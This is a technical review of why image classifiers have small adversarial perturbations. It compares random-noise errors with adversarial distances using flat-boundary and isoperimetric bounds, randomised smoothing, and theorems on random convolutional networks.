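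The clean image can also be much closer to an error than the formula suggests. If the only errors near it form a ball of radius 1 at a distance of 0.01, this noise almost never lands in the ball, so the error rate is practically zero. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, a positive error rate implies only that there is an error within about the length of the noise from the clean image.

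### Clean images in practice

To test the flat-boundary formula on clean images, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified. They compared it with r∗, the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation that PGD could find. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained normally, adversarially or with noise, and the two ImageNet networks, both Inception v3, were trained normally or with noise. Most points lay close to the formula's line, r∗ = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with larger adversarial distances than the formula predicted from its errors under noise.

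This test covers longer distances than the earlier measurements in random subspaces, where perturbations moved at most about 10 r∗ along the boundary. If the boundary is flat, noise that causes errors 1% of the time has a length of about 24 r∗ on CIFAR-10 and well over 100 r∗ on ImageNet. The agreement is therefore some of the best evidence that boundaries are effectively flat for purely random noise.

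However, it is less precise than it looks. Each plotted point is the median over 50 images, and the attack searched only up to a length of 1. If PGD overestimated the distances, the true distances would lie below the line, which is what we would expect if the boundary tended to bend away from the images. Such bending would agree with the negative mean curvature that researchers have measured on several networks.

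In one illustration, Ford and colleagues recovered an adversarial example from random noise alone. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 and a length of about 2.8 caused errors 1.7% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put it 0.11 from the image, and PGD found an error at 0.12. They also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. The average was only 0.33 from the clean image, and the network still mislabelled it. A roughly flat boundary should produce this result, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise that run along the boundary and keeps the part that crosses it.

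When there are many classes, the prediction can fail because the class that appears in a particular noise error need not be the nearest one. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to classify a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with indri were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as indris.

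### Noisy images and other corruptions

To compare networks with the isoperimetric bound, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from every copy. On all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was already close to the maximum that the bound allows for the measured error rate. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing the error rate under noise. A network already near the bound can't become much more robust around noisy images without reducing that error rate.

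Getting the error rate close to zero is hard, even when the network is trained on the same noise. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For about 40% of test images, a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. By the inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of each of these images lie within 0.31 of an error.

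The connection does not extend to every kind of corruption. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and its figures are averages over five severity levels. The figures for contrast and fog are for the most severe level.

| Training | Shot noise | Reduced contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
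| Adversarial | 82.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 19.4% | 38.0% |

Fog and low contrast change an image in a few systematic directions instead of random ones, so the geometry of random noise gives no reason to expect an improvement. The results do show that making a model more robust to small perturbations can make it less robust to other changes.

An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception even for Gaussian noise. Its accuracy at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, although it was more robust to small changes in each pixel. It appears to round pixels towards black or white, which removes small changes but makes its response to larger ones far from linear. Improving adversarial robustness therefore doesn't guarantee better robustness to noise if the boundary has the wrong shape.

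Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend noise as a check on proposed defences. Several published ImageNet defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without moving the boundary away from the inputs, and none of those they tested improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check takes much less computation than a strong attack, but the MNIST network would have failed it even though its adversarial robustness had really improved.

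### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing allows the reverse inference, from good performance under noise to a guaranteed minimum adversarial distance, but only for a modified classifier. This smoothed classifier labels an image with the class that the original classifier gives most often to its noisy copies. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the share of copies given that class, p, exceeds ½, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed label. At σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is again 0.23. They obtained an ImageNet classifier with 49% accuracy against all perturbations shorter than 0.5. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) illustrates, smoothing evens out jagged parts of the boundary, so the guarantee does not apply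 to the original classifier. The guarantee is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because p is estimated from a finite sample.

### Why short noise finds nothing

Sutton and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion about noise. It rests on their bound for a flat boundary and noise from a ball of radius ρ:

½ (1 − r∗²/ρ²)^(d/2).

For a fixed ratio ρ/r∗, the probability that random noise causes an error falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, so searching for adversarial weaknesses with random noise can require exponentially many samples.

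This is compatible with the √d relation because it lets the noise grow with the dimension. If ρ = √d r∗, the bound approaches ½e^(−1/2), or 30%, and the exact probability is about 16% for any large d. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise ten times as long as r∗ crosses a flat boundary with a probability below 10⁻³²⁸. At 100 r∗ the probability is about one in 20,000, and at 388 r∗ it is about one in six. A tester who uses long enough noise needs only a modest number of samples, but must assume that the boundary is flat over that distance to calculate r∗.

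Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to certification methods such as randomised smoothing, but smoothing only has to estimate how often the most common label occurs, not find rare failures. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence that label's probability under the noise is at least 0.99993. That bound guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within a distance of 3.8σ, in any number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues' criticism does apply to testing whether the original classifier has a nearby error that small noise misses.

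### Sloping boundaries and margins

Their theory also covers boundaries that are not flat. They describe the boundary by its height above a plane and assume that this height changes by at most L per unit of sideways movement (Lipschitz continuity). The boundary can have kinks and any amount of curvature as long as its slope never exceeds L.

Suppose an image lies at a distance t from this surface, measured at right angles to the plane. A perturbation of length at most ρ can meet a boundary that has risen towards the image by at most Lρ. It must therefore still advance by t − Lρ, and the flat bound becomes

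½ (1 − (t/ρ − L)²)^(d/2).

The bound is useful only if L is smaller than t/ρ, so noise ten times as long as t requires a slope below 0.1. Slopes under this threshold still weaken the bound. On CIFAR-10, with ρ = 10t, the bound is about one in ten million for a flat boundary but 1% if the slope can be as large as 0.05 (a tilt of three degrees). The condition resembles the one Franceschi and colleagues used in 2018, which keeps the boundary between two parallel hyperplanes, except that here the permitted deviation grows with distance.

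Sutton and colleagues study the role of the margin, the gap between the data and the boundary, using two classes spread evenly over two half-balls of radius 1. The flat faces of the half-balls point towards each other, with the boundary halfway between them. If there is a gap, the chance that noise of fixed length changes a label falls to zero as the dimension grows. The chance doesn't fall to zero if the half-balls touch, and it approaches 25% for noise as long as the radius.

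They base their claim that a margin can hide adversarial weakness on this result, but the √d relation also explains it. In high dimensions, almost all the volume of a half-ball is within a few multiples of 1/√d of its flat face. Without a gap, the typical adversarial distance r∗ therefore shrinks as 1/√d, and noise of fixed length remains about √d times as long as r∗. A gap keeps r∗ from shrinking, so the same noise becomes too short compared with √d r∗.

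### Comparing the measured label changes with a hyperplane

Sutton and colleagues found that random noise changed predicted labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet more often than it would if the decision boundary were flat and at the measured adversarial distance. They found the same at other noise lengths and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

The table gives the share of images whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations, and the share expected if the boundary is flat and the measured adversarial distance is correct. The last column gives the factor by which the attack would have to overestimate r∗ for an image with a flat boundary to have an even chance of a label change.

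| Data | Noise ÷ adversarial length | Measured | Flat boundary | Overestimate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.17% | 0% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.6% | 0% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 41% | 0.003% | 1.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 5 | 13% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 57% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.1 |
| GTSRB | 10 | 36% | 0.02% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10 | 2.5% | 0% | 11 |
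| ImageNet, VGG19 | 10 | 1.4% | 0% | 11 |

Sutton and colleagues copied each grey Fashion MNIST image into three colour channels, which gives 2,352 entries instead of 784. Their attack lengths confirm that the perturbations used more than 784 entries. For one pair of classes, the absolute changes add up to 50.06 on average and the Euclidean length averages 1.76. In 784 dimensions, the sum cannot exceed 28 times the Euclidean length, or about 49.3. Noise seems to succeed too rarely for a flat boundary if each image is assumed to have 784 dimensions. If the noise also covered all 2,352 entries, however, it succeeded too often on Fashion MNIST as well.

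The most likely cause is that the attack overestimated r∗. It searched only along the gradient computed at the image, so it could miss shorter perturbations in other directions. It certainly overestimated r∗ for some images, because noise no longer than the measured adversarial perturbation changed their labels, and no perturbation shorter than r∗ can change a label, whatever the shape of the boundary. This happened for 1.8% of the vulnerable test images in one pair of traffic signs, and for up to 0.26% in the CIFAR-10 pairs.

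The error in the adversarial distance must vary between images. If every CIFAR-10 distance were 1.6 times too long, noise at ten times the adversarial length would change about as many labels as measured, but noise at five times the adversarial length would change almost none. The measurements fit a distribution in which about 40% of the distances are at least 1.6 times too long and 2.6% are at least 3.3 times too long. Errors of this size are realistic, since DeepFool, a more careful attack, overestimated the median distance roughly threefold on some networks.

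Two images show how much the attack could overestimate the distance to the boundary. For a picture of a cat, the attack found a perturbation of length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 changed the label. A flat boundary that produced this error rate would be 0.61 from the image. For an aeroplane, the attack found a perturbation of length 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 3.9 changed the label, which would put a flat boundary at 0.20. A stronger attack on these images would show whether the shorter distances are right.

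The boundary could instead bend towards the images. If each CIFAR-10 image were inside a sphere with a radius of about 130 r∗, noise ten times as long as r∗ would also produce the 41%. This is less likely to be a general explanation, because the mean curvature measured on other networks usually has the opposite sign. Ford and colleagues also found that the flat-boundary relation roughly held on CIFAR-10 when they used PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

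The differences between pairs of classes support the same conclusion. The 41% is the median of nine pairs, which range from 6% to 45%. Noise succeeded on 6.6% of the images for cats and deer, where the adversarial perturbations averaged 0.44, and on 45% for ships and trucks, where they averaged 1.13. A search along one straight line should be more accurate when the boundary is close, although the boundary also has more room to bend over a longer distance.

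On ImageNet, if the decision boundary were flat and at the measured distance, the chance of random noise causing even one error in 2,000 attempts would be less than 10⁻³²⁴. Yet noise caused errors on 2.5% of images. For those images, either the attack would have to have overestimated the adversarial distance r∗ about elevenfold, or the boundary would have to curve around the image with a radius below about 57 r∗.

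How the attack measured distance could account for many of these cases. It tested 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5, so the shortest nonzero length was about 0.02. If Sutton and colleagues used the same lengths on ImageNet, the attack recorded at least 0.02 even for an image 0.0017 from the boundary, an elevenfold overestimate. Roughly 1% of images might be that close if the median adversarial distance is 0.09, the better estimate for a ResNet-50. Some large errors in r∗ would therefore occur even if the attack always chose the best direction.

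### Training on noise

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images to see whether this increased the adversarial distance. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of classes. They drew the noise vectors from a ball with the given radius, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all such vectors have a length close to the radius.

| Noise length in training | Accuracy | Images the attack could change | Mean adversarial length |
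|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Noise of comparable Euclidean length drawn from a cube gave similar results. Strong noise reduced accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and increased the measured adversarial length only slightly. Sutton and colleagues warn that even this increase may be an artefact, because the less accurate networks misclassify images near the boundary, which excludes those images from the comparison.

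The drop from 0.91 to 0.51 after weak noise training may reflect a more effective attack rather than a closer boundary. Noise training can make gradients more consistent around an image, which would help a one-step attack find shorter perturbations. Separating this effect from a real loss of robustness would require a stronger attack.

Ford and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about noise training. Using PGD, they found that it increased both the tolerated noise and the adversarial distance, although adversarial training increased the distance more. Training with noise up to σ = 0.4 reduced their ImageNet network's accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. They drew a new noise level between zero and the maximum for each image, so the training data also included nearly clean images. In the other experiment, noise of length 32 corresponds to σ = 0.58 on practically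 every training image, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

### Why the adversarial distance is small in the first place

The √d relation and the formula for noise errors don't explain why r∗ is small. Sutton and colleagues give an example of an accurate classifier whose boundary is very close to most images. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.02 apart, and the boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres. In 150,528 dimensions, this classifier is right at least 99.97% of the time, because almost all of each ball's volume lies very close to the hyperplane through its centre parallel to the boundary. Most images are therefore about 0.01 from the boundary. The example shows that high accuracy doesn't require a large adversarial distance, but real image classes may not overlap like these balls.

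Other explanations rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to lie close to any sufficiently large set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review one such result, by Shafahi and colleagues. Suppose that the images of a class are spread over the cube of all possible images with a density of at most U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. An image of the class is then either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a label change with probability at least

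1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If images were spread evenly (U = 1), this would exceed 99% at ε = 1 for any number of pixels and any shape of boundary. But real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class in three image collections, adding altered copies to bring each class to at least 30,000 images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−2.91d), which makes U at least e^(2.91d). The guarantee is then uninformative until ε reaches about 160, and the cube's diagonal is only 166. The volume estimates are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the theorem to explain perturbations of length 1.

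Their attacks became easier at higher resolution in the sense that fainter perturbations were enough to fool the model, but the Euclidean distance to the boundary increased. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per entry needed to fool 90% of images fell from 0.000242 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 × 400. Because the larger images have 39 times as many entries, the Euclidean length of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.6.

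Networks with random weights offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the distribution of images. The boundary of a random linear classifier without a constant term passes through the origin, and its normal is unrelated to the image x. The image vector is therefore nearly parallel to the boundary, just as random noise is, and the distance from x to the boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d. This is the root-mean-square pixel value, roughly 0.5 for an ordinary photograph.

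Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the label, and its length is of order ‖x‖/√d if most entries of the image are not close to zero. The proof shows that the score is probably small, that its gradient is not, and that the gradient barely changes over the length of the step, so the score falls almost linearly until its sign changes. The proof does not need to assume low curvature, because near-linearity over this short distance follows from the random weights.

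*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had given a less precise distance, with a proof that also covers ReLU networks. Rotating the input doesn't change the statistics of a network with random first-layer weights, so a fixed image behaves like a randomly rotated one. If both labels are common among the rotated images, an isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that most of them are close to the decision boundary. The conclusion applies to clean images, unlike the bound that Ford and colleagues use, because the randomness is in the network rather than the image.

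Both theorems are most informative for inputs with many channels per position, but a colour photograph has only three. They also describe untrained networks, and training changes the weights and can move the boundary. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples also exist in trained networks, but those proofs cover only two-layer networks.
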